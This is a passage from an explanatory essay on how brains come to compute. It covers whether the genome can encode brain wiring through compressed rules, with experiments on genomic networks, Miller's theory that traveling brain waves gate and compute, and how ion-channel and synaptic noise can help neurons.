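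Other ways of counting change the size of the gap but don't close it. *Lost in translation* uses a much lower estimate of one bit per synapse, which still leaves the genome short by a factor of about 17,000. The gap would be wider if we also recorded the strength of each synapse, or if we left out the DNA that builds the rest of the body. Even the marbled lungfish's genome, which is more than 40 times the size of ours, would be about 15,000 times too small for our wiring list.

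A genome can be large enough to specify all the wiring of a small nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, about 7,000 synapses and nearly the same wiring in every individual of an inbred strain. According to Shuvaev and colleagues, a table of all its possible connections takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million. The genome could in principle hold the full table more than 2,000 times over. The human genome is about thirty times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has some 14 billion times as many synapses.

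Both sides of the debate can use this calculation. Byrnes and Cannell take the small genome as a sign that most of the brain's detailed wiring must come from learning. *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in different people. However, that conclusion holds only for wiring that no short rule can produce. In Zador's example, each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. The genome would need only a few bits to encode this rule, which would wire a grid of any size identically in every individual.

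Real development also follows rules, some of which depend on chemical markers on cell surfaces that growing fibres use to find their targets. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a plain list of the mouse brain's connections would take about 10 terabytes, but says development needs less, because such a list allows for many arrangements that a growing brain would never produce. It proposes that as cells divide, the family relations between them create gradients of gene activity across the tissue. Growing fibres can follow these gradients, so the process that makes the neurons also helps connect them. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), from Zador's laboratory, likewise concludes that the genome must hold a compressed set of rules rather than a look-up table.

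A short rule can also be an instruction to learn. Zador mentions the rule "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", which specifies a very complicated network in a few words. But a brain that inherited this rule would still have to search for the network, and its skill at Go would come from experience. The genome's brevity therefore doesn't show whether rules or learning fill in the missing detail, and chance may fill in some of it too. Proponents of inheritance need to show that a short rule can produce a network that performs a complicated task before it has any experience. Grids and repeated modules are easy to generate, but Shuvaev and colleagues doubt that such structures could directly encode something as specialised as a spider's ability to build a web.

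### A small network that writes a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a large artificial network could work straight away with weights generated by a much smaller one. The large network, called the phenotype network, performs a task such as recognising handwritten digits. The small one, the genomic network, represents the genome. It receives labels for two neurons of the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. In the digit experiment, each label is ten 0s and 1s, loosely modelled on the presence or absence of chemical markers on a cell. Running the small network once for every pair of neurons produces all the connections of the large one.

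The researchers trained the two networks in alternation:

1. They gave the large network random weights and trained it briefly on its task. For digits, each round of this training used 10,000 images.
2. They trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights. It received the labels of a pair of neurons, and the training reduced the difference between its output and the actual weight.
3. They replaced the large network's weights with the small network's output. The small network had too few parameters to memorise every weight, so this was only an approximation.
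4. They trained the large network again from this new starting point and repeated the cycle, 500 times in the case of digits.

The procedure searches for a genome *G* that minimizes *J* = *E*₀(*G*) + γ*H*(*G*), where *E*₀ is the large network's error before any training of its own, *H* is the genome's complexity, and γ sets the penalty for complexity. In practice, the researchers measured complexity by the number of parameters, fixed the size of the small network, and reduced the error as far as they could.

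The table gives the results for two image tasks where guessing would be right 10% of the time. "Compression" is the number of parameters in the large network divided by the number in the small networks that generate it.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
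| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of thing | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the digit task, at 322-fold compression, fewer than 2,000 parameters generated a network that immediately recognised 94% of new digits. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the network depended on the pattern of connections and not just on their typical strengths. The method also worked for two video games. In one, BeamRider, the network played almost as well as a fully trained one at about 3,500-fold compression.

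In the photograph task, the compressed networks started at a higher level but then improved at the same rate as networks that had reached that level from random weights. Zador's scaffold is supposed to make learning rapid, but here it only raised the starting point. In the simulations mentioned earlier, evolved structure made learning about ten times faster, which suggests that the result depends on the kind of structure and the task.

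Transfer to new tasks gave mixed results. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a small network on digits and used it to set the starting weights of a large network, which then trained on pictures of clothes. The large network learned somewhat more slowly than one with random starting weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. Transfer from photographs to pictures of house numbers worked much better. Ordinary transfer, which copies all the trained weights, cut the training time from about 20 passes through the images to one. Transfer through the small network did equally well with 1/92 as many parameters.

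In the same experiment, the researchers also transferred only some of the large network's nine layers. With just the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for direct copying. The early layers appear to contain features useful for many kinds of image, and compression extracted them well. Transferring the last two layers slowed learning, probably because those layers were specific to the original photographs.

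In a third task, a simulated cheetah had to run as fast as possible. Networks that started from random weights often learned odd solutions, such as sliding on the cheetah's back. With a genomic network and only 4.9-fold compression, the cheetah ran normally from the first attempt. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, both the compressed networks and direct copies of uncompressed ones performed poorly at first, but the compressed ones adapted much faster. Compression seems to have excluded solutions that worked only in the original setting.

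These experiments show that networks can be both skilled and highly compressible, but not that compression could reach the 600,000-fold that the human brain would need. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that much greater compression may be possible in theory, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label, so the smallest possible genomic network grows very slowly compared with the number of connections. However, a network that small might not generate useful weights, and recognising digits is far simpler than human thought.

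The procedure also differs from natural selection because its second step writes what the large network learned during its "lifetime" back into the genome. This is Lamarckian inheritance, the passing on of acquired skills, which animals can't do. Shuvaev and colleagues reply that ordinary evolution can have a similar effect. If animals that are quick to learn a useful behaviour leave more offspring, selection can gradually make the behaviour innate, a process known as the Baldwin effect.

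### Growing brains and copied modules

Later work replaced the Lamarckian step with simulated evolution. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026) evolved a compact generator that takes the positions of two neurons and the animal's age, and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They tested it on two simulated growing nervous systems, one based on a young fish and one arranged as a ring. The simulated animals had to follow moving stripes or swim towards a light. Young animals have to survive while their brains are still growing, so a realistic genome needs to produce a working circuit at every age.

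When Fehrman and colleagues evolved a generator at only the youngest or only the oldest age, it generally failed at other ages. One evolved only for the mature fish often made the younger fish spin continuously. A generator evolved at just three ages usually worked at the ages in between as well. The connections changed substantially as the simulated fish grew, although their behaviour stayed much the same. The generator controlled only the connections. The researchers decided when each neuron appeared, where it went and how quickly it responded, all of which a real genome has to arrange.

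*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) compares networks grown from a compact genome with randomly wired ones and reports an 8.4-fold advantage in competence for the grown networks. Changing the connections during a network's lifetime also helped, but the grown layout remained the main influence on performance. The paper acknowledges that the comparison includes only 65 competent random networks and that the random networks drew their weights from a different distribution. Another kind of compact genome might do equally well.

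A genome can save even more information by reusing parts. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built networks from copies of a single module of 20 to 80 neurons. In one task, a network reads a stream of zeros and ones and must report whether the sum of the last few digits is odd or even. They trained one module to handle the last two digits, then added a copy to handle three, another to handle four, and so on. The wiring inside every copy stayed the same, so only the links between modules and the final readouts needed further training.

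Hamidi and colleagues set those links in two ways. In the direct method, they trained every link separately, which for modules of 80 neurons meant 6,400 new weights for each added module. In the indirect method, a small generator with three layers of 16 neurons produced all the links, and training changed only the generator. Its parameter count stayed nearly constant as the task became harder. Both kinds of network learned to handle up to 40 digits. With small modules, the generated networks also withstood random changes to their weights better, though the generator saved fewer parameters at that size.

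The generator's links followed a common pattern. The correlation between the links of different modules was 0.67–0.90, compared with 0.05–0.14 when the researchers trained the links directly. This is a small-scale example of how evolution could enlarge a brain by copying a useful module many times and supplying one rule to join the copies, so having many more neurons than a mouse would not require a much longer genome. But each new module in the experiment only had to remember one more digit, which is a much smaller change than the difference between a mouse and a person. Hamidi and colleagues also trained the generator by backpropagation and left simulated evolution for future work.

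### What evolution's data can pass on

An advocate of learning can reply that if evolution counts as learning, all this inherited structure also came from data, only older data. Deer mice dig as they do because of what happened to their ancestors' burrows. The small network in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments contained a compressed record of thousands of digit images.

But very little of those older data can reach an individual. Everything a species has gained from hundreds of millions of years of selection has to fit in the genome's 6 billion bits, along with the instructions for the rest of the body. When engineers reuse a trained network, by contrast, they usually copy all or most of its weights, including the details of what it learned.

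A child therefore inherits structure, which can reflect regularities that lasted for many generations but can't include the words of the local language. Zador suggests that the bottleneck may even be useful, because it favours general rules over details that matter only in one situation. He notes that the human genome is only average in size for a mammal, although genomes can grow much larger, as the lungfish's has. The results with simulated cheetahs and the early layers of image networks fit his suggestion, but the failed transfer from digits to clothes shows that compression does not guarantee generality.

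If an ability depends on data from the individual's own life, an experiment that changes those data should change the ability. An ability that depends on data from the ancestors' lives should survive the change, as burrowing did in the fostered deer mice. Most human abilities probably draw on both kinds of data, so researchers have to find out which parts of an ability change with experience.

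## The case that brain waves compute

Natural selection and learning can explain how the brain's connections become useful, but people can also change what they are doing within a fraction of a second. A driver who is chatting can turn her full attention to a child in the road much faster than her brain can rewire itself. The neuroscientist Earl Miller thinks brain waves, the rhythmic electrical activity of large groups of neurons, make such quick changes possible. He set out this theory with Scott Brincat and Jefferson Roy in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in 2026. According to the Picower Institute at MIT, where all three work, they argue that traveling waves both coordinate networks of neurons and perform analog computation, which uses continuously varying physical quantities rather than discrete symbols.

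If the theory that brain waves compute is right, a complete list of a brain's neurons and synapses would leave out part of how it thinks. The theory makes several separate claims, and some have much better evidence than others.

### How rhythms arise and travel

A group of neurons becomes rhythmic when its activity triggers inhibition that then suppresses that activity. Excitatory neurons, which make their neighbours more likely to spike, also stimulate inhibitory neurons, which make their neighbours less likely to spike. The inhibition quietens the excitatory neurons, so the inhibitory neurons lose their input and fall quiet too. Excitation then builds up again and the cycle repeats. Van Bree, Levenstein and colleagues note in *Decoupling Measurements and Processes* that a single neuron can also oscillate, because some currents through its membrane raise its voltage and others lower it.

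Charged particles moving in and out of neurons create an electric field in the surrounding tissue. An electrode inside the brain records changes in this field as a voltage, called the local field potential. Electrodes on the scalp record a blurred version, the electroencephalogram (EEG). Researchers sort rhythms in these recordings into frequency bands, including theta (about 4–8 cycles a second, or hertz), alpha (about 8–12 hertz), beta and gamma. The boundaries vary. Picower Institute accounts of Miller's work put alpha and beta together at about 10–30 hertz in one place and 15–35 hertz in another, with gamma at 35–60 hertz.

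When activity across a whole patch of cortex rises and falls together, the wave stays in place. In a traveling wave, each spot peaks slightly later than the one before it, so the peak moves across the brain's surface. Sayak Bhattacharya, who studied these waves in Miller's laboratory at MIT, compares them to a stadium wave, which travels through the crowd although each spectator only stands up and sits down.

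Slow connections between neurons can produce the delay. Within one area of the cortex, many neurons communicate through thin horizontal fibres that lack myelin, the insulation that speeds up signals. The review *Traveling waves across scales* gives a speed of 0.1–0.5 metres per second for signals within the first visual area, compared with 1–11 metres per second between visual areas. At 0.2 metres per second, a signal takes 20 milliseconds to cross 4 millimetres, so more distant neurons become active later. *Spontaneous traveling waves naturally emerge from horizontal fiber time delays* (Davis, Benigno and colleagues, 2021) shows in a model of spiking neurons that such delays are enough to produce traveling waves.

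*Traveling waves across scales* warns that a measured wave is not always a signal crossing the brain. When a brief flash activates a series of visual areas, signals pass from one area to the next in less than 10 milliseconds, but each area takes roughly 25–70 milliseconds to build up its response. The peaks then appear one after another, like a wave, at a speed that mostly reflects how slowly each area responds.

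Waves are common in people too. Joshua Jacobs of Columbia University led a 2018 study of 77 people with epilepsy who had electrodes on the surface of their brains. Scientific American's *"Traveling" Brain Waves May Be Critical for Cognition* reports that nearly two thirds of the electrodes belonged to clusters that oscillated at a shared frequency, and that two thirds of these clusters showed traveling waves. During a memory task, waves in the frontal and temporal lobes began to move in a more consistent direction about half a second after a prompt to recall something. Participants responded faster when the waves were more consistent.

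### Waves as stencils

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, supports planning and following rules. Miller's theory starts from the finding that many neurons in this region respond to several cues and tasks. Each of these neurons therefore belongs to several overlapping networks, and something has to determine which network is active at a given moment.

Miller and his colleagues propose that the slower alpha and beta waves control where and when activity can appear in the brain. These waves arise from neurons whose connections store memories and goals. Where the waves are strong, they suppress the faster gamma waves and the spikes that carry information from the senses. Where they weaken, gamma activity rises and the neurons there can take in or express information. The Picower Institute compares the slow waves to stencils. The brain can change the pattern of these waves in a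 moment without changing its wiring.

Miller and other researchers call this idea "spatial computing". The 2023 paper that introduced it, *Working memory control dynamics follow principles of spatial computing*, describes a task in which an animal sees two objects, remembers them briefly, and then judges whether two test objects match them in the same order. The memories of the two objects occupy different places in the network. To compare the first test object with the first memory, the brain only needs to weaken the beta waves where that memory is held. The control signal can specify a location without specifying the object remembered there, so the same signal could work for any object.

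Chen, Brincat and colleagues (2025), in *Oscillatory control of cortical space as a computational dimension*, tested the theory on monkeys. They recorded spikes and waves with four arrays of electrodes in the prefrontal cortex while the animals performed two working-memory tasks and one categorisation task. The theory made five predictions:

1. Alpha and beta waves should reflect the rules of the task.
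2. Spikes should reflect the sensory information.
3. The waves should form distinct spatial patterns across the cortex.
4. The spikes should carry less sensory information where and when the waves are strong, and more where they are weak.
5. The strength and timing of the waves should correspond to how well the animal performs on each trial.

All five held. The spikes carried sensory information and the waves did not. Both reflected the rules, but the waves did so more strongly. In the categorisation task, the waves also grew stronger as the categories became more difficult. Unusual wave activity accompanied the animals' errors about the order of the shapes, but not their errors about which shapes had appeared.

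The pattern of errors supports the theory well, since a general lapse of attention would probably have affected both kinds of judgement. But Chen and colleagues recorded the waves without changing them, so some other process could have produced both the waves and the behaviour. The laboratory that developed the theory also ran the tests. According to the Picower Institute, Miller said more evidence is needed and the theory should also account for how waves travel.

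Other laboratories have also found that strong alpha waves and weak spiking go together, but their evidence doesn't show which causes which. The 2024 paper *Distractor inhibition by alpha oscillations is controlled by an indirect mechanism* describes the view that alpha waves appear in the EEG because inhibition silences neurons rhythmically, about ten times a second. Silencing more neurons in each cycle makes the recorded wave stronger. A strong wave may therefore only be a sign that inhibition has already silenced neurons in that part of the brain.

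Traveling waves may also help the brain read out memories. Han, Brincat, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied theta waves in the frontal eye field, a region of the frontal cortex that helps direct gaze. The waves swept across the brain's map of visual space from top to bottom. Performance on a working-memory task depended on both the target's location and the wave's phase (the point it had reached in its cycle), as we would expect if the wave scans the remembered scene one part at a time.

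### Waves and faint targets

The best evidence that waves affect perception comes from John Reynolds's laboratory at the Salk Institute. For *Spontaneous travelling cortical waves gate perception in behaving primates* (2020), Davis, Muller and colleagues recorded from a visual area called MT in two awake marmosets, which are small monkeys. The electrodes detected waves around ten times a second. The waves arose without any outside trigger and travelled at 0.1–0.6 metres per second, which matches the speed of spikes in horizontal fibres.

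The marmosets had to keep their eyes still until a faint target appeared in one of two places at an unpredictable time. If a monkey looked at the target within half a second, it got juice. The researchers set the target's contrast so that each monkey noticed it about half the time. They checked whether the wave passing over the matching place in the cortex helped predict if the monkey would notice the target.

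In one part of each wave cycle, neurons are more excitable, and spontaneous spikes were about twice as likely as in the opposite part. The chance of detecting the target varied with the phase of the wave by 33% in one monkey and 35% in the other. Neurons also responded more strongly to the target when the excitable part of the wave arrived at the right time. On trials without an organised wave, the phase of the local voltage had no significant effect on this response. The wave state also predicted success better than pupil size, a common measure of arousal, or the neurons' response to the target.

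The waves did not make the monkeys more likely to look towards a target when none was present, so they changed the monkeys' sensitivity, not their willingness to guess. This result links waves to behaviour more closely than simply finding waves during a task would. It is still a correlation, because the researchers did not create or block any waves, and it comes from only two animals.

The result also gives only limited support to the claim that waves compute. Since the target appeared at an unpredictable time, the monkeys could not have prepared a helpful wave for it. The wave sometimes helped and sometimes hindered, much as random neural activity might. To perform a useful computation, waves would have to bring the excitable phase to where the animal needs it.

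### How electric fields influence neurons

Miller and his colleagues also claim that waves influence neurons through the brain's electric field, an effect called ephaptic coupling that doesn't require synapses. In their account, spikes generate a wave, the wave's field grows, and the field then makes neurons more or less likely to spike. An abstract of Miller's 2025 Society for Neuroscience lecture, in Neuronline's *Cognition Emerges From Neural Dynamics* (2025), compares neurons to telegraph wires that also give off radio waves.

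A common objection is that the brain's fields are too weak. Van Bree and colleagues collected measurements, which the table compares in volts per metre:

| Field strength (volts per metre) | Where it occurs or what it does |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | theoretical minimum that can affect a neuron despite random noise |
| 0.2–0.5 | weakest external fields that have shifted the timing of spikes |
| 1–2 | slow waves in the cortex |
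| 2–20 | brief bursts of activity in a healthy hippocampus |
| nearly 70 | hippocampus during epileptic discharges |
| 20–100 | external field that makes a quiet neuron spike |

A slow wave in the cortex is 10–100 times too weak to make a quiet neuron spike, but it can advance or delay the spike of a neuron that is already close to spiking. Van Bree and colleagues conclude that the waves' electric fields are probably not too weak to matter, though they call their overall answer "preliminary and tentative".

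The alpha and beta waves that control thinking in Miller's theory may produce weaker fields than the table gives for slow waves. Slow waves are large and occur especially during sleep or low arousal, while Davis and colleagues point out that the alert cortex mostly produces faster and smaller fluctuations.

Two other kinds of evidence support ephaptic coupling. Van Bree and colleagues describe an experiment in which activity kept spreading through a slice of hippocampus after researchers blocked both chemical synapses and direct electrical connections between cells. Simulations suggested that fields of realistic strength could explain the spread. Miller and a colleague simulated groups of neurons and compared the results with recordings from a spatial task. The simulations predicted the recordings better when the field fed back weakly into the neurons, though not in every task condition.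 The effect probably also varies between circuits, because a field influences a neuron most when the field runs along the neuron's long axis.

Speed is a weaker argument for fields than it first appears. Miller emphasises that fields act much faster than the brain can change its synapses, but so do ordinary spikes. Van Bree and colleagues report that synchronous fields spread at about 0.1 metres per second, compared with 0.3 for signals along axons. At these speeds, crossing a centimetre of cortex takes about 100 milliseconds through fields and 33 through axons, and the insulated fibres between areas are faster still. So a field might coordinate nearby neurons that have no synapses between them, but axons would be quicker over longer distances.

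### Computing by interference

The most ambitious part of the theory concerns what happens when waves cross. Suppose two waves have the same frequency, with amplitudes (heights) *A* and *B*, and one is ahead of the other by a phase difference *p*, where 360 degrees is a full cycle. If the voltages simply add, the total at their meeting point at time *t* is

*A* cos(ω*t*) + *B* cos(ω*t* + *p*) = (*A* + *B* cos *p*) cos(ω*t*) − (*B* sin *p*) sin(ω*t*),

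where ω sets the frequency. This is a single wave of the same frequency. The square of its amplitude *R* is (*A* + *B* cos *p*)² + (*B* sin *p*)², and since cos² *p* + sin² *p* = 1, this simplifies to

*R* = √(*A*² + *B*² + 2*AB* cos *p*).

Two waves of amplitude 1 therefore produce an amplitude of 2 when they are in step, 1 when they are 120 degrees apart, and 0 when they are 180 degrees apart. Other phase differences give every value in between. The Picower Institute says two waves can represent any value from the negative to the positive sum of their amplitudes, which is the range of the voltage at a single moment. The amplitude of the combined wave can't be negative, and ranges from the difference between *A* and *B* to their sum.

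Interference between waves could help the brain compute. For example, a neuron might spike only when the amplitude of the wave at its location exceeds 1.5. One wave of amplitude 1 could not make it spike, but two could if their phases were within about 83 degrees of each other. The neuron would in effect detect whether two events in the brain were happening at nearly the same time. A slight shift in the timing of one wave could change whether the neuron spikes without changing any synapse. Waves could cross in many places at once, with a separate calculation at each crossing.

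Real brain waves may not follow this formula. It holds only if both waves have the same frequency. A wave of 20 hertz and one of 21 hertz would drift through every phase difference once a second, so their combined amplitude would keep changing. The waves that Davis and colleagues recorded mixed a broad range of frequencies that shifted from moment to moment. The formula also holds only if waves add without disturbing each other, but neurons inhibit one another and spike abruptly when they reach a threshold.

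Waves that do disturb each other might still compute. In *Distributed Dynamical Computation in Neural Circuits with Propagating Coherent Activity Patterns*, Gong and van Leeuwen (2009) simulated a sheet of spiking neurons in which small patches of activity formed and moved around. They counted a patch at a particular position as 1 and its absence as 0. When two patches, *a* and *b*, came close together, they inhibited each other and changed direction. When the researchers deleted *b* before the two met, *a* kept to its original path.

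A patch at *a*'s altered position therefore represented "*a* and *b*", while a patch at its original destination represented "*a* and not *b*". Computers use logical operations like these, which do not rely on continuous values as analog computation does. Gong and van Leeuwen assigned these meanings to the positions themselves and did not give the simulated circuit a task. Their model shows that colliding activity could support logic, but not that any brain uses it this way.

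Miller does not claim that anyone has observed analog computation by brain waves. "This is a theory," he said, and he plans to look for signs of it in recordings. One sign would be that neurons where two waves cross respond as the formula predicts when the phase difference changes but the strength of each wave stays the same. Stronger evidence would come if researchers could shift the phase of one wave and change the animal's decision in the direction the formula predicts.

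### Whether waves are by-products

Many neuroscientists have long suspected that brain waves are an epiphenomenon, meaning that the brain's work produces them but they have no effect on that work. Van Bree and colleagues give the example of a locomotive's steam whistle, which does not move the train.

They think the argument often goes wrong because people use the same words for different things. A local field potential is a recording, which can't influence the neurons it records, but the electric field being recorded could. The word "oscillation" is ambiguous too. Someone who says that alpha oscillations support attention may mean that the electric field acts on neurons, or that the neurons generating the field support attention by spiking rhythmically.

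Under the second meaning, waves could matter even if the field itself has no effect. In the marmoset experiment, horizontal fibres could have carried excitation across the cortex as ordinary spikes, making the target easier to detect. Spatial computing could also rely on rhythmic inhibition through synapses. Ephaptic coupling is needed only for the claim that neurons also respond to the field.

To test whether rhythms cause anything, researchers need to change them. Van Bree and colleagues describe an experiment in which a weak alternating current over the frontal and parietal areas changed people's reaction times on a working-memory task when it oscillated at 6 hertz but not at 35 hertz. The effect also depended on the phase difference between the currents in the two areas, as we would expect if relative timing matters. But van Bree and colleagues warn that an artificial field may differ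 from the brain's own fields in strength and pattern. It may also act by changing ordinary communication between neurons. In either case, the result would not show that the brain normally uses its own fields this way.

Miller also draws on research he did with the anaesthesiologist Emery Brown, which found that three drugs with different molecular effects disrupt brain waves in similar ways as they cause unconsciousness. But a drug that disrupts waves also disrupts the spiking and synaptic activity that generate them, so the finding cannot show whether waves play an active role or are a side effect.

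Recordings of information flow raise the same problem. Hubbell, in *How Brain Wave Tuning Maintains Consciousness*, reports a 2026 Kyoto University study which found that information in the awake cortex tends to travel in the same direction as the waves. The waves might steer the information, or both might follow the same fibres.

### Waves that experience has shaped

Reynolds and his colleagues, including two who worked on the marmoset study, have since proposed a different role for waves. In a 2026 review in *Neuron*, they propose that waves in the visual cortex help the brain build a model of the world, and that experience shapes the connections that generate the waves. According to the Salk Institute's *Why do we have traveling brain waves?* (2026), they suggest that waves adjust perception from moment to moment, hold a record of recent input, predict what will happen next, and store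 and replay sequences of events.

A wave can hold a record of recent input because, at any moment, activity farther from its starting point reflects earlier input. At a speed of 0.2 metres per second, activity 4 millimetres from the starting point reflects the input there 20 milliseconds earlier, and activity 8 millimetres away reflects the input 40 milliseconds earlier. Learning could turn this record into a prediction. If objects in one part of the visual field usually move to the right, repeated experience could strengthen the connections that carry activity in the matching direction, so that activity reaches the neurons representing an object's next position before the object gets there.

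Reynolds compares this with large language models, which learn the statistical structure of text and use it to generate more. He suggests that the brain may be "a biological generative model built from the ground up by experience". On this reading, synapses hold what a person has learned, and waves are part of the synaptic activity that puts it to use.

Miller agrees that knowledge is stored in the synapses. He thinks waves help determine which stored memories and goals are active at any moment. So neither theory proposes that waves replace learning as the source of what a person knows. Sergei Gepshtein, a Salk researcher who developed a wave-based model of visual perception, also says his model complements the traditional one, according to Discover's *Study Suggests Brain Processes Information Like Ocean Waves*.

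An account based only on synapses may leave out information we need to explain a brain's behaviour. If waves arise entirely from spikes, synapses and delays, a sufficiently detailed simulation of those parts would produce the waves automatically. But if ephaptic coupling is important, the simulation would also need the shape of each neuron and its position in the electric field, because two brains with identical connections could behave differently.

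Learning may also depend on waves. According to an abstract of a talk at the Fields Institute in Toronto, the sleep spindle, a rhythm of 11–15 hertz that helps consolidate long-term memories, forms a wave that rotates in a preferred direction. Many synapses change according to when neurons are active, so a wave that determines the timing of this activity could influence what the brain remembers.

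Some of what produces the waves must be inherited, since horizontal fibres grow according to developmental rules, and networks with many feedback connections tend to oscillate anyway. An experiment could test whether experience also contributes by raising animals where objects move in unusual ways. If Reynolds and his colleagues are right, the animals' waves should come to reflect those movements. Waves that looked the same as those in other animals would more likely be an inherited feature of the tissue.

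Waves alone also do little to explain why people are more intelligent than other animals. The modelling paper *Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex* lists reports of waves in several species and many parts of the brain. Miller and his colleagues found that in several mammals, including humans, gamma waves are strongest in the upper layers of the cortex and beta waves are strongest in the deeper layers. If waves contribute to human intelligence in particular, human waves must differ in some important way, or people must have more knowledge or more neurons for the waves to coordinate.

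### Artificial networks with waves

Engineers can test whether rhythms are useful for computation by building them into artificial networks. In *The functional role of oscillatory dynamics in neocortical circuits*, Effenberger, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did this with a recurrent network, whose connections form loops so that its earlier activity affects its later activity. Its units are harmonic oscillators, which behave like a weight on a spring. After an input pushes a unit, it keeps swinging at its own preferred frequency, so its motion holds a trace of past input. The researchers could adjust the network to oscillate or not.

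With oscillations, the network learned faster than recurrent networks without them, tolerated noise better and used its parameters more efficiently. It also closely reproduced patterns of activity in real neural tissue. The result suggests that evolution could have had a reason to preserve brain rhythms, but it can't show that brains use them as this network does, and it doesn't establish Miller's more specific claims about electric fields and interference.

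Waves can also perform a network's computations without any separate units. The 2024 paper *Beyond-local neural information processing in neuronal networks* cites work by Hughes and colleagues showing that wave physics can act as an analog recurrent network and process signals that change over time. This supports the basic idea behind Miller's theory by showing that a physical medium can compute through its waves. However, engineers can choose and adjust the medium for the task, while brain tissue also has to keep its neurons alive and let them communicate in other ways.

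Other models start with a particular mental ability. *A hybrid biological neural network model for solving problems in cognitive planning* (2022) uses waves of neural activity to solve planning problems. As evidence that brains might have something similar, it describes recordings from the motor cortex of awake monkeys, where properties of traveling waves were related to the position of the target the monkey was about to reach for.

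The oscillating network of Effenberger and colleagues still had to learn from data, but its rhythms acted as an inductive bias that helped it learn more quickly. Its efficiency also means that two networks with equal numbers of parameters can differ in ability because their units behave differently over time. If the same is true of brains, the number of synapses is an imperfect guide to a brain's ability, even when we know how much experience it has had.

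## What randomness in neurons contributes

If an experimenter gives a neuron exactly the same input twice, its spikes will differ slightly in timing, often by a millisecond or less. Computer chips are built to avoid such variation. Some people therefore see randomness as a basic difference between brains and machines, and perhaps as part of what makes people intelligent.

A neuron may respond differently to the same stimulus on a second trial because the circuit around it is in a different state, so variation between trials is not always noise (random disturbance that carries no signal). Irregular spikes can even be a sign of an efficient code, since an obvious pattern would mean that part of the message was redundant.

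### Where the noise comes from

A neuron's membrane contains ion channels, proteins that let charged particles through when they open. Heat makes them open and close at unpredictable moments. In a large cell the effects of many channels average out, but in an axon thinner than about 0.3 micrometres a single channel that opens by chance can set off a spike. These false spikes become far more frequent as axons get thinner, and below about 0.1 micrometres they would make an axon useless. The thinnest axons in many species are close to that limit, so channel noise seems to limit how many connections a brain can fit into a given volume.

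Synapses are even noisier. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, put the probability that a spike makes a brain synapse release its transmitter at 0.2–0.8, with measurements in living animals towards the low end. When a synapse does release transmitter, the size of the response varies. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* found that synaptic noise overshadowed ion-channel noise in a detailed simulation of cortical tissue.

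Two neurons often share several synapses, which makes their connection more reliable. If each synapse releases with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *N* fail together with probability (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*. *Distinct transmission sites within a synapse for strengthening and homeostasis* simulated connections in the cortex with three to five synapses and a release probability of 0.3–0.5. With those values, the connection fails 3% to 34% of the time. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* reports data in which connections fail 30–40% of the time even with ten release sites, which would mean that each site releases on only about one spike in ten.

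Other connections are much more reliable. *Layer Specific Development of Neocortical Pyramidal to Fast Spiking Cell Synapses* found median failure rates of 5–6% in connections from excitatory neurons to a fast-firing type of inhibitory neuron in slices of rat cortex. The brain can evidently build reliable connections, so the unreliability of the others needs an explanation.

### Noise that helps weak signals

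An input that stays just below a neuron's threshold produces no spikes and passes on no information, but if the input fluctuates, it will sometimes cross. Researchers call this benefit of noise stochastic resonance. In a simplified model that Rusakov and colleagues use, the chance *q* that an input makes the neuron spike is

*q* = Φ((*μ* − *θ*)/*σ*),

where *μ* is the average strength of the input, *θ* is the threshold, *σ* is the size of the noise, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With the threshold set at 1, the formula gives these results:

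| Noise (*σ*) | Chance of a spike, weak input (0.8) | Chance of a spike, strong input (1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 66% |

The noise makes the neuron better at passing on the weak input and worse at passing on the strong one. The model leaves out spikes that noise sets off without any input. In a real neuron, too much noise would cause so many of these false spikes that they would hide the signal, so only a moderate amount helps. Experiments have shown that noise can benefit paddlefish, which sense electric fields, and can improve human balance.

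Noise can compensate for a badly set threshold, but so can changing the neuron's excitability. Rusakov and colleagues simulated a neuron with 50 synapses, each of which released transmitter half the time. The neuron rarely spiked when every release had the same effect, and spiked fairly reliably when the effects varied by about 5%. Making it more excitable worked even better. They conclude that a neuron with a perfect threshold would transmit the most information without noise.

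Real thresholds are unlikely to stay perfect, because learning keeps changing the strength of synapses and the excitability of neurons. Noise then ensures that some signals get through. It also widens the range of inputs to which a neuron responds gradually, which changing the threshold can't do. Both effects help neurons transmit signals, but they explain little about reasoning.

### Noise as a way of weighing possibilities

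A more ambitious theory gives noise a role in handling uncertainty. A line drawing of a cube can represent two different solid shapes, and people see first one and then the other, not a mixture. On this theory, the brain samples interpretations, settling on one at a time and visiting each in proportion to its probability.

Buesing, Bill and colleagues (2011), in *Neural Dynamics as Sampling*, proved that a network of randomly spiking neurons can do this. Each neuron in their model represents a statement that may be true or false. A spike sets the statement to "true" for a short time *τ*, after which it returns to "false" unless the neuron spikes again. The network samples correctly if each neuron's voltage *v* equals the logarithm of the odds that its statement is true, given the current states of all the other neurons. *Probabilistic inference in discrete spaces can be implemented into networks*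 writes this rule as

*v* = ln [*P*(true, given the others) / *P*(false, given the others)].

A neuron at rest then spikes at random, at an average rate of *eᵛ*/*τ*.

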